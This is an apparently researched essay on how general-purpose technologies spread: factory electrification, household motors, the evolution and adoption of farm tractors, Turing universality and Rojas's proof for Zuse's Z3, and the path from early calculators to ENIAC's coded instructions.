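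By 1900, being near a power plant had raised labour productivity in an industry at the 75th percentile of power use by 4% relative to one at the 25th percentile. By 1920 the difference was about 11%. Factories near the plants also soon had more capital per worker, a smaller share of craftsmen and a wider variety of occupations. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, they found no clear gain until 1930, which is the lag that David described. They conclude that electricity raised productivity quickly wherever it was cheap, and that the national gain was delayed because cheap power spread slowly.

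Their result for 1920 is firmer than the one for 1900. The main estimates rely on a map of hydroelectric plants from 1912. When they instead used the few large plants that already existed in 1900, the estimates were much noisier and the gains appeared only by 1920. The evidence of reorganisation is also indirect, because census tables do not record where machines were placed.

*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) tracks 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, as the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Mills that electrified raised their output per worker by about 10% relative to those that did not. Damron compared each mill with its own earlier record, so permanent differences between mills, such as a better site, cannot explain the gain, but a change that happened at the same time as electrification, such as a new manager, still could.

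Some of Damron's evidence supports David. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills with none, while those that combined it with steam or water had no clear advantage. New mills overwhelmingly chose electricity after 1915, well before it had displaced steam and water in older mills. Other evidence fits Fiszbein and colleagues better. In industries outside textiles, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify than those over 70 kilometres away, but factories between 30 and 70 kilometres away were no more likely to do so than those farther away. Damron adds a third obstacle, a shortage of capital. Corporations electrified more often than partnerships and sole owners, mostly because they had more money invested.

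The two sides disagree less than they appear to, since David and Wright also blamed expensive power. Fiszbein and colleagues have weakened the idea that managers needed decades to learn what to do with motors. Old buildings and costly electricity seem enough to explain most of the delay.

A gain of 10% per mill is also small beside the 72% rise in output per hour during the 1920s. Cotton may have gained unusually little from electrification, since Damron finds a gain of about 25% among the factories in other industries that he could trace over time. In studies he cites, electrification accounts for between a quarter and half of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital together) in the 1920s, which leaves at least half to other causes.

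### One motor for the whole house

Households faced a small version of the choice between group and unit drive. In 1918 the mail-order company Sears, Roebuck advertised a "Home Motor", a small electric motor with attachments for running a sewing machine, fan, food mixer or grinding wheel. That made it one of the most general-purpose electric machines of its day.

Sharing a motor made sense while motors were expensive. Sears's spring 1918 catalogue also introduced the company's first electric portable sewing machine, the Franklin, which cost $38.75 according to Sears Archives. In 1913 Sears had sold a portable without a motor for $6.75. Wartime inflation explains some of the difference, and the Franklin may have been a better machine in other ways, but electric sewing was clearly expensive.

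A family that ran five appliances from one motor saved the cost of four motors. But someone had to move the motor each time the family switched appliances, and the fan could not run while the mixer was in use. The motor was also a compromise, because a fan needs to spin fast for hours, while a mixer has to turn slowly against a stiff load. As small motors became cheaper, sharing one saved less money but was still just as inconvenient.

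Appliances with built-in motors largely replaced separate motors with attachments. The motor remained general-purpose for manufacturers, who could put much the same design into a fan, a vacuum cleaner or a washing machine, as microprocessors later went into products of every kind. But the fan's buyer could use its motor only to move air. Attachments survived mainly where the tasks were similar enough for one motor and housing, as with the blades of a food processor.

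## The farm tractor, from ploughing to every field task

A farm tractor is an engine on wheels that pulls or powers other equipment, such as ploughs, planters and mowers. Like the Sears motor, it does different jobs depending on what its owner attaches. American farm records show how its scope (the range of tasks it could do at a useful cost) grew over about thirty years, and how farmers responded.

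The first tractors appeared in the 1870s and ran on steam. They weighed more than 30,000 pounds without water, according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, and sank into all but the driest soils. Gasoline models went on sale in 1902 and at first weighed nearly as much. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, name the Bull of 1913 as the first truly small tractor and Henry Ford's Fordson of 1917 as the first mass-produced one. In 1922 Ford cut the Fordson's price from $625 to $395.

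These machines were good at ploughing and at breaking up ploughed soil, and a belt from the engine could drive a threshing machine. But they could not cultivate corn or cotton, a job that involves passing between the rows to kill weeds while the crop is growing. The Fordson's body was too low to clear the plants, and its wheels were a fixed distance apart, so it would have crushed much of the crop.

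### Why corn farmers kept their horses

A 1922 study by G. B. Gunlogson found that the common type of tractor could do 77% of the field operations in growing grain, but only 38% of those in row crops. Gross (2017) uses these figures in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* to explain why farmers in the Corn Belt, the corn-growing states of the Midwest, were slow to buy tractors.

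A tractor that did 38% of the work replaced a smaller share of the horses. By Gunlogson's estimate, a corn farm needed four to six horses for the jobs the tractor could not do, and five or six could run the entire farm without a tractor. A farmer who bought one might therefore be able to sell one horse, or none, and had to feed the rest all year.

Wheat farmers had more to gain. White reports an estimate that ploughing took 60% of the power needed to grow wheat in a year, and farmers often kept one or two extra horses just for the ploughing season. A tractor that could only plough could replace those extra horses. But it had to do nearly every job to replace the whole team, so the last few tasks it took over could be worth more to a farmer than the first few.

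### How the tractor took over more jobs

In 1922, International Harvester, Ford's main competitor, began offering the power take-off, a spinning shaft that carries power from the tractor's engine to the machine behind it. Until then, towed machines with moving parts had drawn their power from a wheel rolling along the ground, so their blades slowed whenever the tractor did. The power take-off made tractors much better at pulling harvesting equipment, and later machines such as corn pickers and hay balers used it too.

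The company next changed the tractor itself. Its records first mention a general-purpose tractor in 1919. In 1921 its executives voted to stop paying for the project, which survived only because the firm's president had set aside special funds. The company tested the resulting tractor, the Farmall, in Texas in 1923, built small numbers in 1924 and sold it widely from 1925. The Farmall stood high off the ground, and farmers could adjust the distance between its wheels to suit the rows, so it could cultivate corn and cotton as well as plough and mow. It combined two existing machines, the tractor and the motor cultivator, an expensive machine that manufacturers had been selling separately. John Deere brought out a general-purpose model in 1928 and Allis-Chalmers in 1930.

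Allis-Chalmers introduced rubber tractor tyres in 1932. Steel wheels were slow and they damaged fields, so farmers still used horses for hauling. With rubber tyres, a tractor could haul loads and travel between widely separated fields. Olmstead and Rhode add that the tyres made pulling up to 50% more efficient in some uses. Within six years, 95% of new American tractors had them.

Harry Ferguson's three-point hitch reached the market on Ford tractors in the late 1930s. Earlier tractors dragged implements from a bar at the back. Ferguson's design held the implement at three points, used hydraulics to raise and lower it, and kept a plough level on uneven ground. Gross cites the historian Robert Williams, who describes a "frantic race" to build implements for the new hitch. Some were kinds farmers had never seen, such as tanks, pumps and booms for spraying fertiliser and pesticide.

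White considers the tractor's basic design settled by about 1938, but a tractor still could not harvest corn or cotton without a machine built for the purpose. Corn pickers arrived in the 1920s and spread slowly. In 1940 Iowa had about 22,000 corn pickers and 128,500 tractors. A practical cotton picker came only after the Second World War. Manufacturers later gave pickers and combines (machines that cut and thresh grain in one pass) their own engines and cabs. Farmers who bought these were choosing special-purpose machines again, even though their engines sat idle outside the harvest.

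### Wheat counties and corn counties

Gross's 2018 study in the *RAND Journal of Economics* separates two ways a technology can spread. It can grow in scope, so that more people could use it, or in scale, so that a larger share of its potential users adopt it. Suppose tractors are useful on half of all farms and 40% of those farms have one, so 20% of all farms own a tractor. Ownership could double through scale, if the share of those farms with a tractor rose to 80%, or through scope, if a new design made tractors equally attractive to the other half.

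To tell these apart, Gross used farm censuses for 1,033 counties in twelve Midwestern states. If scope mattered, tractors should have spread first where farmers grew wheat and caught up in corn country only after general-purpose models became common. He measured each county's crops in 1925 so that the result would not be affected if farmers later changed crops because of the tractor.

Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with a tractor rose by an extra 4.4 percentage points for every additional 10 points of a county's farmland in wheat. Additional corn made almost no difference. From 1930 to 1940 the pattern reversed, with an extra 4.1 points for the same increase in corn and almost nothing for wheat. Gross's figures for individual states show the same sequence.

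| Farms with a tractor | 1920 | 1925 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota (wheat) | 15% | 21% | 44% | 59% |
| Kansas (wheat) | 10% | 17% | 36% | 54% |
| Iowa (corn) | 9% | 17% | 29% | 55% |
| Illinois (corn) | 9% | 18% | 31% | 52% |

The historian Sally Clarke had offered another explanation, that Corn Belt farmers could not get credit until New Deal programmes supported crop prices and lending in the 1930s. Gross replies that around 1930 about 80% of Midwestern farms had a car but only 25% had a tractor, and that farmers in the Dakotas bought tractors in the 1920s despite widespread foreclosures. The difference between wheat and corn remained when he accounted for farm size, mortgage debt, New Deal spending and several other factors. The age of the tractors is perhaps his most direct evidence. In 1940, tractor owners in corn counties were much more likely to have a model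 from after 1935, while those in wheat counties were more likely to have one from before 1930.

The state figures complicate this story, because Iowa and Illinois kept pace with Kansas until 1925 using tractors that could not cultivate corn. The tractor's limited scope evidently reduced the market in corn country but did not eliminate it. The wheat states pulled ahead only in the late 1920s, and the combine may have been part of the reason. Olmstead and Rhode cite Nicholas Sargen's finding that a tractor's profitability in the Wheat Belt depended on whether the farmer also adopted a combine. If the combine did contribute, the tractor's scope was still growing, but through a new implement for wheat.

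The reversal in the 1930s came from slower adoption in wheat country rather than a surge in corn country. In Iowa the share of farms with tractors rose by about 2.5 percentage points a year both before and after 1930. In North Dakota the annual gain fell from 4.6 points to 1.5, and in Kansas it halved. The general-purpose tractor probably kept Corn Belt farmers buying through the Depression, when sales slowed elsewhere.

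Gross estimates that if tractors had spread as readily with corn as with wheat, 32% of Midwestern farms would have had one in 1930 instead of 26%. The additional tractors would have saved 111 million hours of work a year, equal to about a tenth of the region's hired farm labour. By 1940 the difference would have almost disappeared.

### Why the narrow design came first

Gross also built a model to explain why manufacturers made a specialised tractor before a general one. In simplified form, the share of potential users who adopt the tractor for a given crop is:

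*adoption = F((general quality + crop-specific quality) × implement quality)*

*F* rises with the quantity in brackets and levels off as it approaches 100%. Because the terms are multiplied, improving a tractor gains no customers among farmers who have no implements to use with it. Suppose wheat farmers have suitable implements and corn farmers have none. The manufacturer earns most by first improving the features that only wheat farmers need, because general features cost more to develop. Once those gains run out, general features become worthwhile. They give other firms a reason to design corn implements, which then makes corn-specific features worth adding.

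This order depends heavily on the assumptions. Corn farmers did have cultivators, for example, although they had designed their work around horses. Gross shows that the same order can arise if both crops have implements but one is a larger market or cheaper to serve. The model also implies that manufacturers will spend too little on generality, since part of the reward goes to implement makers. This fits the fact that International Harvester nearly cancelled the Farmall and Ford never started a similar project.

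### How long horses lasted

Olmstead and Rhode count 26.7 million horses and mules on American farms at the peak in 1918. By 1960 there were fewer than 3 million draft animals, and the number of tractors had grown from about one million in 1929 to more than 4.5 million. How quickly tractors appear to have replaced animals depends on the measure.

| United States | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1959–60 |
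|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms with a tractor | 4% | 14% | 23% | 47% | 72% |
| Farms with horses or mules | about 93% | 80% | 72% | 54% | 31% |
| Tractors' share of farm pulling power | 11% | 40% | 65% | 88% | 97% |

In 1940 about four-fifths of the farms with tractors still kept horses or mules. Some of these animals did jobs that the farm's tractor could not do, or did badly. Horses had also become cheaper to buy and to feed. Their price, adjusted for inflation, more than halved between 1915 and 1925, partly because tractors were replacing them, and falling crop prices made feed cheaper. A farmer who already owned a team often had little reason to get rid of it.

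Horse breeders changed course much sooner. By the mid-1920s the number of registered breeding males in six major states was typically less than a third of what it had been ten years earlier. From then on, horses made up only 15 to 30% of new investment in farm power, except at the bottom of the Depression. Breeding fell when only a small fraction of tractors could cultivate row crops, so the Farmall cannot have caused the decline. Tractors were only part of the cause, because cars and trucks were also replacing horses in towns. The number of horses off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

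In the cotton South, the need to pick cotton by hand delayed the use of tractors for all other tasks. Gross, drawing on work by the economist Warren Whatley, explains that landowners needed many pickers and secured them with year-long contracts. Since those workers were there anyway, a tractor for the spring work saved little. In Texas and Oklahoma, where migrant workers did the picking, the share of farms with tractors rose from 8% to 21% during the 1930s. In most of the rest of the South, it reached only 4%.

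### Was the Farmall a jump?

The Farmall greatly increased what one tractor could do on row-crop farms. In 1940 an International Harvester vice-president told Congress that the tractor had brought power to "all field operations" for the first time. He was praising his own company's product, and cotton farmers still had no practical mechanical picker, but the Farmall could do nearly all the work before the harvest. Gunlogson's 38% is the only earlier figure for row crops, so we can't establish a trend or calculate how many years ahead of it the Farmall was. On wheat farms, where older tractors already did most of the work, the Farmall added much less.

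The general-purpose tractor took about a decade to become standard. Gross's production figures for four major manufacturers show that general-purpose models made up 9% of output in 1925–28, 33% in 1929–32 and 82% in 1933–36. Olmstead and Rhode report a slower change, with general-purpose models at 38% of sales in 1935 and 85% in 1940.

Tractor adoption did not jump. The share of American farms with a tractor rose from 3.6% in 1920 to 7.4% in 1925 and 13.5% in 1930. By AI Impacts' straight-line formula, the 1930 figure was only three years ahead of the earlier trend, and it was slightly behind a doubling trend. The share rose by 9.9 percentage points in the 1920s and by 9.6 in the 1930s, as general-purpose models took over. The Depression surely held sales down, so the Farmall may have had a large effect that doesn't show up in these totals.

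## Universal computation as a mathematical threshold

Since 1936 mathematicians have had an exact definition of a machine that can do every computation. Nobody can say exactly what a completely general farm machine would be, because nobody can list every farm task. Gunlogson's figure of 38% for row crops depended on the jobs farmers did in 1922, and Ferguson's hitch later led to new jobs, such as spraying pesticide.

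Universality is a computer's ability to carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough memory and time. Nielsen, in *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*, compares this flexibility to that of a car that folds up into a bicycle and out into an aeroplane. Nielsen also explains that being programmable is a weaker property, which means only that people can change what a machine does by giving it different instructions. The Jacquard loom was programmable in this sense, but no set of cards would make it do long division.

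### Turing's machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing arrived at the definition while investigating whether a mechanical procedure could determine, for any statement in a standard logical system, whether the system's rules prove it. To show that no procedure could, he first had to define what a mechanical procedure is. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) starts from a person calculating on paper, whose memory is necessarily limited.

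A Turing machine has an unlimited paper tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its state and the contents of the scanned square together determine what it writes on the square, which way it moves, and which state it enters next. A table of these rules defines the machine completely.

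The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a four-state machine that adds two numbers. Zero is written as 1, one as 11, two as 111 and so on, and a 0 separates the two numbers.

| State | If the square holds 1 | If the square holds 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | write 0, move right, enter state 2 | never happens |
| 2 | leave it, move right, stay in state 2 | write 1, move right, enter state 3 |
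| 3 | leave it, move left, stay in state 3 | leave it, move right, enter state 4 |
| 4 | write 0, move right, stop | never happens |

To add one and two, the machine starts on the leftmost 1 of 110111. Bold type marks the scanned square.

| Steps taken | State | Tape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | **1** 1 0 1 1 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 **1** 0 1 1 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 1 **0** 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 1 1 **1** 1 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 1 **1** 1 1 1 |
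| 5 | 3 | 0 **1** 1 1 1 1 |
| 6 | 3 | **0** 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 **1** 1 1 1 1 |
| 8 | stopped | 0 0 **1** 1 1 1 |

The machine has filled the gap between the two numbers and erased two surplus 1s, leaving four 1s, which represent three. The same table adds numbers of any size because the tape holds the numbers, so the table does not have to grow with them.

### A machine that imitates other machines

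The adding machine is special-purpose, and multiplication would need a different table. Turing's universal machine also has a fixed table, but the user writes a description of another machine on its tape for it to follow.

Turing devised a code for these descriptions. A state is the letter D followed by one A for state 1, two As for state 2 and so on. A symbol is a D followed by some number of Cs. In the encyclopedia's version, 0 is D and 1 is DC. One rule of the adding machine is "in state 2, on a 0, write 1, move right and enter state 3", which becomes:

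*DAA D DC R DAAA*

The universal machine's tape holds all the rules in this form, followed by a record of the imitated machine's tape. The record marks the imitated machine's position by putting its state just before the scanned symbol. After two steps of the sum above, the record is:

*D DC DAA D DC DC DC*

The universal machine finds the state and the symbol after it, here DAA and D, and compares them with the start of each rule until it finds a match. It then copies the record to the end of the tape, making the changes that the rule requires:

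*D DC DC DAAA DC DC DC*

This is the adding machine's tape after three steps. The universal machine then repeats the process. It only finds, compares, copies, marks and erases letters, and it needs no rules about addition. To switch it from adding to multiplying, the user writes a different description on the tape.

There is also an exact upper limit on what universal machines can compute. Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every machine description, whether the machine described will keep printing digits forever. All universal machines share the same limit because each can simulate the others. One may be faster or easier to use than another, but it can't compute anything the others couldn't eventually compute.

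Nobody could prove that Turing's machines can do any computation, because "any computation" was an informal idea before Turing. Nielsen quotes him as saying that all arguments for the claim must be "appeals to intuition". Two other logicians independently reached similar results. Alonzo Church proposed a very different definition that turned out to be equivalent to Turing's, and Emil Post described something almost identical to Turing's machines. This agreement is good evidence that all three had found the same thing. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a firmer basis for the claim. Every computation is a physical process, so if the laws of physics imply that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, it can also do any computation.

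### How little universality requires

A universal machine needs a stored state, a way to make its next step depend on earlier results, and memory that can grow. The Jacquard loom lacks the second, because the woven cloth doesn't affect which card comes next. A simple pocket calculator stores a result, but its user decides what to do with it.

Very simple systems can meet all of these requirements. *Conditional Branching is not Necessary for Universal Computation in von Neumann Computers* (Rojas, 1996) shows that a processor with a single register (a slot for the number it is working on) needs only four simple instructions to be universal, provided that its programs can modify themselves. An even simpler case is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so there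 are 2⁸, or 256, possible sets of rules. According to Wolfram Science, at least four of these are universal, including rule 110. To use rule 110 as a computer, someone would have to encode the program and data in the starting pattern of a row with no fixed length.

### A universal calculator with no branches

The Z3, which the German engineer Konrad Zuse completed in 1941, shows how different universality and usefulness can be. It was a calculator built from electrical relays and could add, subtract, multiply, divide and take square roots, following instructions on a punched tape. Joining the ends of the tape made it repeat the instructions. It had no conditional branch, an instruction that sends the machine to a different part of the program depending on a result, so it seems to lack one of the requirements for universality.

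Rojas (1997), in *How to Make Zuse's Z3 a Universal Computer*, proved that arithmetic could make up for the missing instruction. (The proof appeared in a journal in 1998.) Suppose a program has ten sections and only the fourth should take effect. The Z3 cannot skip the other nine, so it runs all ten, and the program uses arithmetic to cancel the effects of the nine. Each section calculates a switch, *t*, which is 0 if the section is the chosen one and 1 if it is not. Wherever the section would have stored a new value in memory, it stores this instead:

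*t × old value + (1 − t) × new value*

If the old value is 7 and the new one is 5, the result is 5 in the chosen section and 7 in every other section.

The switch also has to come from arithmetic. If *z* is the number of the chosen section and *i* the number of the section now running, the program calculates:

*d = (z − i)²*

*g = d ÷ (d − 0.001)*

In the chosen section, *d* and *g* are both zero, but in any other, *g* is slightly more than 1. In section 2, for example, *d* is 4 and *g* is about 1.00025. The program removes the extra fraction by adding 65,536 and then subtracting it. Because the Z3 stored numbers with limited precision, the sum, 65,537.00025, loses its fraction, and the subtraction leaves exactly 1.

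The same method lets the program read a memory cell whose number it has just calculated, although the Z3 had no instruction for this. The program reads every cell it might need and keeps only the value from the right one. It can then look up rules in a table, and so imitate any Turing machine whose tape fits in its memory. To stop the loop, Rojas numbers the stopping state 0 and has the program divide 0 by the current state's number at the start of each round, because the Z3 halted on undefined operations such as 0 ÷ 0.

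Rojas explains that the method works because the hardware already branches when it multiplies and divides. His program lets the programmer control that branching.

The construction is too slow to be useful in practice. By a rough count, checking one memory cell takes ten arithmetic operations. To imitate one step of the adding machine above, the Z3 would look up the new symbol, the direction and the new state in three eight-entry tables, read one of six tape squares and write to one of six. Each step would therefore involve checking 36 cells, which takes 360 operations. At about one operation a second, the speed Zuse remembered, adding one and two in eight steps would take 48 minutes. The Z3's ordinary addition instruction would take about a second. Rojas agrees that nobody would program the machine this way.

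### Deutsch's jump to universality

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that universality is a general pattern in the history of ideas and technology. People improve a system step by step for some limited purpose, until one more improvement gives it unlimited reach within its domain. He calls this a jump to universality, and his examples include numerals, alphabets and computers. (He also expects AI to arrive by such a jump.)

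*Book Review*, an online summary of the book, describes his treatment of numerals. The ancient Greek system could express numbers only up to a limit. Tallies and Roman numerals had no such limit, but larger numbers were increasingly awkward to write. The Hindu-Arabic system can express any whole number with ten symbols, because a digit's value depends on its position.

An alphabet has a similar advantage over a script with a separate sign for each word. According to a review on the website Fourmilab, an alphabet can record every word that uses the sounds it covers, including words nobody has spoken yet. Another example in the review is the genetic code, which is the same in yeast and in people.

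Deutsch also argues that a jump to universality requires a digital system, because only a digital system can correct small errors before they accumulate. If an analogue machine inflates a value by 0.1% at every step, the value is 2.7 times what it should be after 1,000 steps. A machine that handles only 0s and 1s can treat a slightly faint 1 as a 1, which removes the error.

Deutsch's examples from computing are three wartime machines: the British codebreaking machine Colossus, Zuse's calculator, and ENIAC, which the US Army wanted for aiming guns. He writes that all three had the necessary technology but none was "quite configured" for universality. In his account, ENIAC made the jump after the war, when people used it for weather forecasting and work on the hydrogen bomb.

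Numerals fit the thesis less well than some of the other examples. The Hindu-Arabic system was a dramatic change, but it improved on tallies only in efficiency, because tallies could already express any whole number. Writing 1,000 takes a thousand tally marks but only four digits. *The Busy Beaver that Ate the Tree* presents the same history as one of growing practical reach, from finger counting through tallies and Roman numerals to positional notation.

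"Universal" also needs a stated domain. Hindu-Arabic digits alone can't express a half, and the English alphabet has no letters for the clicks of some southern African languages. Deutsch can reply that each system is universal for its own domain, but people choose where an alphabet's domain ends and can redraw it to suit the example. Computing is the only case where a mathematical definition sets the boundary.

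In *The Machine as Data*, the mathematician Cooper (2015) criticises Deutsch's account of ENIAC and insists that universality "does not happen by accident" and that designers have to build it in. He accepts that Colossus and similar machines might be able to run any program in principle, but reserves "universal" for machines that, like Turing's, handle programs in the same way as data. Under this stricter definition, Rule 110 is not a clear counterexample, even though nobody designed it as a computer. Cooper adds that accidental universality would be hard to recognise. The Z3 supports this point, since Rojas proved it universal more than fifty years after Zuse finished it.

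### Finite memory, slow machines and unnoticed universality

Every real machine has limited memory, so none is universal by the strict definition. Rojas begins by saying that nobody has ever built a universal computer. In an online discussion, *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, one commenter concludes that there is "no jump to universality because there is no jump to infinity". Another replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it.

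That reply is mostly right. A computer's owner can usually add memory without changing the processor, just as the adding machine can use more tape without a new table. Processors can only address a certain amount of memory, so somebody eventually has to change them too, but this is a limit on size. A machine that lacks conditional behaviour has a different problem, which more memory would not solve. (The Z3 is an awkward case, because Rojas's program has to get longer whenever the memory grows.)

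A more serious objection is that universality doesn't guarantee speed or ease of use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some computable functions might need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. Nielsen gives a less extreme example. Ordinary computers can simulate any physical process that quantum computers can, but they are often so slow at simulating quantum processes that the task "may as well be impossible". Two universal machines can therefore differ enormously in what they can do in practice, because that depends on how much time and memory they need.

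Deutsch's earlier work also offers an answer to this, since it uses "universality" only for machines that do not need impracticably large resources. This rules out the Z3 but makes the threshold less sharp, because what is impracticable changes as hardware improves. A better defence is that universality changes the kind of obstacle that remains. If a universal computer cannot do some computable task, it lacks speed, memory or a suitable program, and engineers can work on all of these without inventing a new kind of machine, whereas a tractor too low to clear the corn needed a new design.

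Some machines also seem to have been universal without anyone noticing or benefiting. Benjamin Wells argued in 2003 that ten Colossus machines together could imitate a universal Turing machine. Britain had ten in 1945, yet the codebreaker Jack Good recalled that nobody could get a Colossus to do even long multiplication. Deutsch can accept much of this, since he thinks the builders of the first computers did not particularly intend to make them universal. But these cases make it harder to infer a sudden historical change from the mathematical threshold. Colossus and the Z3 gained no new uses from being universal in principle, because their users had no practical way to use that universality.

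## From single-purpose calculators to the stored-program computer

The people who built the first computers were concerned more with practical problems than with universality. Haigh (2013), in *'Stored Program Concept' Considered Harmful*, found very few references to Turing's theory in their discussions, which dealt with unreliable vacuum tubes, the shortage of memory and the time it took to set up a new problem. Early machines that could change tasks easily were slow, and the fastest one took hours or days to set up for a new task. No machine combined electronic speed with quick program changes across a wide range of problems until 1948.

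### Calculators for one kind of problem

In the 1820s the English mathematician Charles Babbage began designing the Difference Engine, which would produce mathematical tables by addition alone. For example, the gaps between the square numbers 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, each 2 more than the last. A machine that holds 16, 7 and 2 can add 2 to 7 to get the next gap, 9, and then add 9 to 16 to get the next square, 25. The same method works for any polynomial, given enough columns of wheels, and polynomials can approximate logarithms and sines over short ranges. The operator could start a different table just by setting new starting numbers, but the machine could only make tables.

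Babbage's later Analytical Engine would have been far more general. He planned for it to follow instructions on punched cards, like those of the Jacquard loom, and to choose its next step according to earlier results. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, describes it as a sketch of the first programmable digital computer. Babbage completed neither machine. (Nordhaus adds that a modern attempt to build the Difference Engine failed, but the one that the Science Museum in London finished in 1991 works.)

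The machines that sold well did much less. According to Nordhaus, manufacturers had built about 910,000 calculating machines by 1920, and nearly all commercial models before the Second World War were designed only for addition. The American inventor Herman Hollerith's electric tabulator, first used on a large scale in the 1890 census, was even more specialized. It used holes punched in cards to count how many people fell into each category, and could not subtract, multiply or divide. In a government test it processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, or about one every two seconds. Later punched-card machines could do more arithmetic, and operators changed a machine's task by moving wires on a plugboard.

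The differential analyser, which Vannevar Bush and his colleagues completed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1931, was general within one class of mathematics, differential equations. It was an analogue machine, which means it represented numbers by physical quantities, in this case the rotation of shafts. Its main component, the integrator, was a small wheel resting on a spinning disc. The farther the wheel sat from the centre of the disc, the faster it turned, so its total rotation measured the area under a curve. Operators connected several integrators with shafts and gears so that the machine's motion obeyed the equation they wanted to solve.

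Such a machine could solve many differential equations, but it could not sort census cards or add up a payroll. *Description of the ENIAC and Comments on Electronic Digital Computing Machines* (Eckert, Mauchly and colleagues, 1945) explains its other limits. The machine was fast because all its parts worked at once, but a bigger problem needed more integrators. Its accuracy also depended on how precisely its parts were made, and they wore down, whereas a digital machine could be made more accurate by adding digits.

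During the war, engineers built digital machines that were easier to switch between tasks. The Z3 and the Harvard Mark I, which IBM built largely from its standard parts and moved to Harvard in 1944, both read their instructions from punched tape, so users could change the calculation by changing the tape. But both relied on moving parts, and according to Eckert and colleagues, such machines took between half a second and five seconds to do one multiplication. The British Colossus was electronic and much faster. Operators could change its tests with switches and plugs, but only to attack a particular kind of cipher.

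Simply attaching a tape reader to an electronic machine would not have given users both advantages. IBM's SSEC calculator of 1948 took roughly this approach. It could add two numbers in 285 microseconds (millionths of a second) but usually spent much longer waiting for the next instruction from the tape.

### ENIAC as a kit of parts

ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, avoided that delay because its users wired each program into the machine. The US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory wanted ENIAC to calculate firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim. The laboratory already had two differential analysers, a large punched-card operation and about 200 people calculating by hand, but it could not keep up.

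The University of Pennsylvania started work on ENIAC in July 1943. Eckert and colleagues, who ran the project, report that the first plans were for a device to solve mainly one kind of differential equation, and that they changed the design to make it "(reasonably)" all-purpose. They argued that a set of specialised machines could easily cost more than one flexible machine. U.S. Army Ordnance's *The ENIAC* (1961) records that the contract grew from $61,700 to $486,804.22. Generality probably explains only part of the increase, since nobody had built an electronic machine on this scale before.

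The finished machine had almost 18,000 vacuum tubes in 40 panels. Twenty of its units were accumulators, which could each hold a ten-digit number and add another number to it. Other units multiplied, divided, found square roots, and read or punched cards. The units sent digits to each other as electrical pulses, such as seven pulses for a 7. A unit started when it received a separate pulse.

To add the number in ENIAC's accumulator 6 to the number in accumulator 8, an operator set switches so that accumulator 6 would send and accumulator 8 would receive, and connected the two with a cable for the digits. The operator then ran control cables to both units so that the same pulse would start them, and another cable from accumulator 6 to the unit that had to act next. A full problem needed hundreds of these settings. W. Barkley Fritz, who worked on ENIAC, later called the process "analogous to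 the design and development of a special-purpose computer".

The number of parts limited what a program could contain. The multiplier had 24 controls, each of which defined one multiplication, so a program could include at most 24 multiplications, although it could repeat them. Ten counting devices controlled the repeated sections, and spare controls on another unit could not substitute for an eleventh.

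Estimates of the set-up time vary, from the several hours mentioned by Eckert and colleagues to much longer. *A Logical Coding System Applied to the ENIAC* (Clippinger, 1948) gives a day. Franz Alt, who used the machine, remembered several days of plugging in wires and many more of checking them. The differences probably reflect the size of the problem and whether the estimate includes checking. Learning the machine also took time. According to Columbia University's computing history, the original six programmers had no manuals and taught themselves from circuit diagrams.

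ENIAC's set-up time hardly mattered for firing tables. The same sequence of operations might run for several days, so the designers thought they could disregard the time spent on set-up. It mattered much more to scientists who wanted to run many different problems.

### How ENIAC became programmable by numbers

In the spring of 1947, the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to use ENIAC to simulate nuclear chain reactions for the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. He realised that operators could wire the machine just once, to carry out a fixed set of basic instructions. *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) reconstructs how his collaborators did this. Adele Goldstine, who had written the most detailed guide to the machine, drafted a plan by July. Jean Bartik, one of the original programmers, led a group that worked out alternatives with the Army's staff.

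The planners gave each instruction a two-digit code and stored the codes on ENIAC's three function tables. These were banks of knobs, and an operator could set each knob to any digit from 0 to 9. The designers had meant them to hold tables of numbers. The machine could read any line at electronic speed, and one line held up to six instructions.

To turn each two-digit code into an action, ENIAC used a new unit called the converter, which read the digits and sent a pulse along a wire reserved for that code. Permanent cables carried the pulse to the units that had to act. Each instruction was therefore a small program of the old kind, which operators set up once and never changed. For instance, the instruction that fetched numbers from a function table triggered six actions.

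Goldstine also divided up the twenty accumulators, which had all been able to do arithmetic. She assigned three to control, nine to storage alone, and eight to arithmetic, with totals building up in accumulator 15. One control accumulator held the number of the current function-table line, which normally went up by one at the end of each line. An instruction could replace that number to make the program jump to another line. A conditional jump did so only if the number in accumulator 15 was positive.

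Clippinger lists the codes from a November 1947 version, in which four codes add the numbers in accumulators 1 and 2. Before installing anything, the team replaced this version with a larger set of codes that worked on the same principle.

| Code | What happens |
|---|---|
| 00 | Accumulator 15 is set to zero |
| 31 | The number in accumulator 1 is added to accumulator 15 |
| 32 | The number in accumulator 2 is added to accumulator 15 |
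| 03 | The total moves to accumulator 3 |

To use the number in accumulator 4 instead of accumulator 2, the operator changes 32 to 34 by turning one knob. No cable moves.

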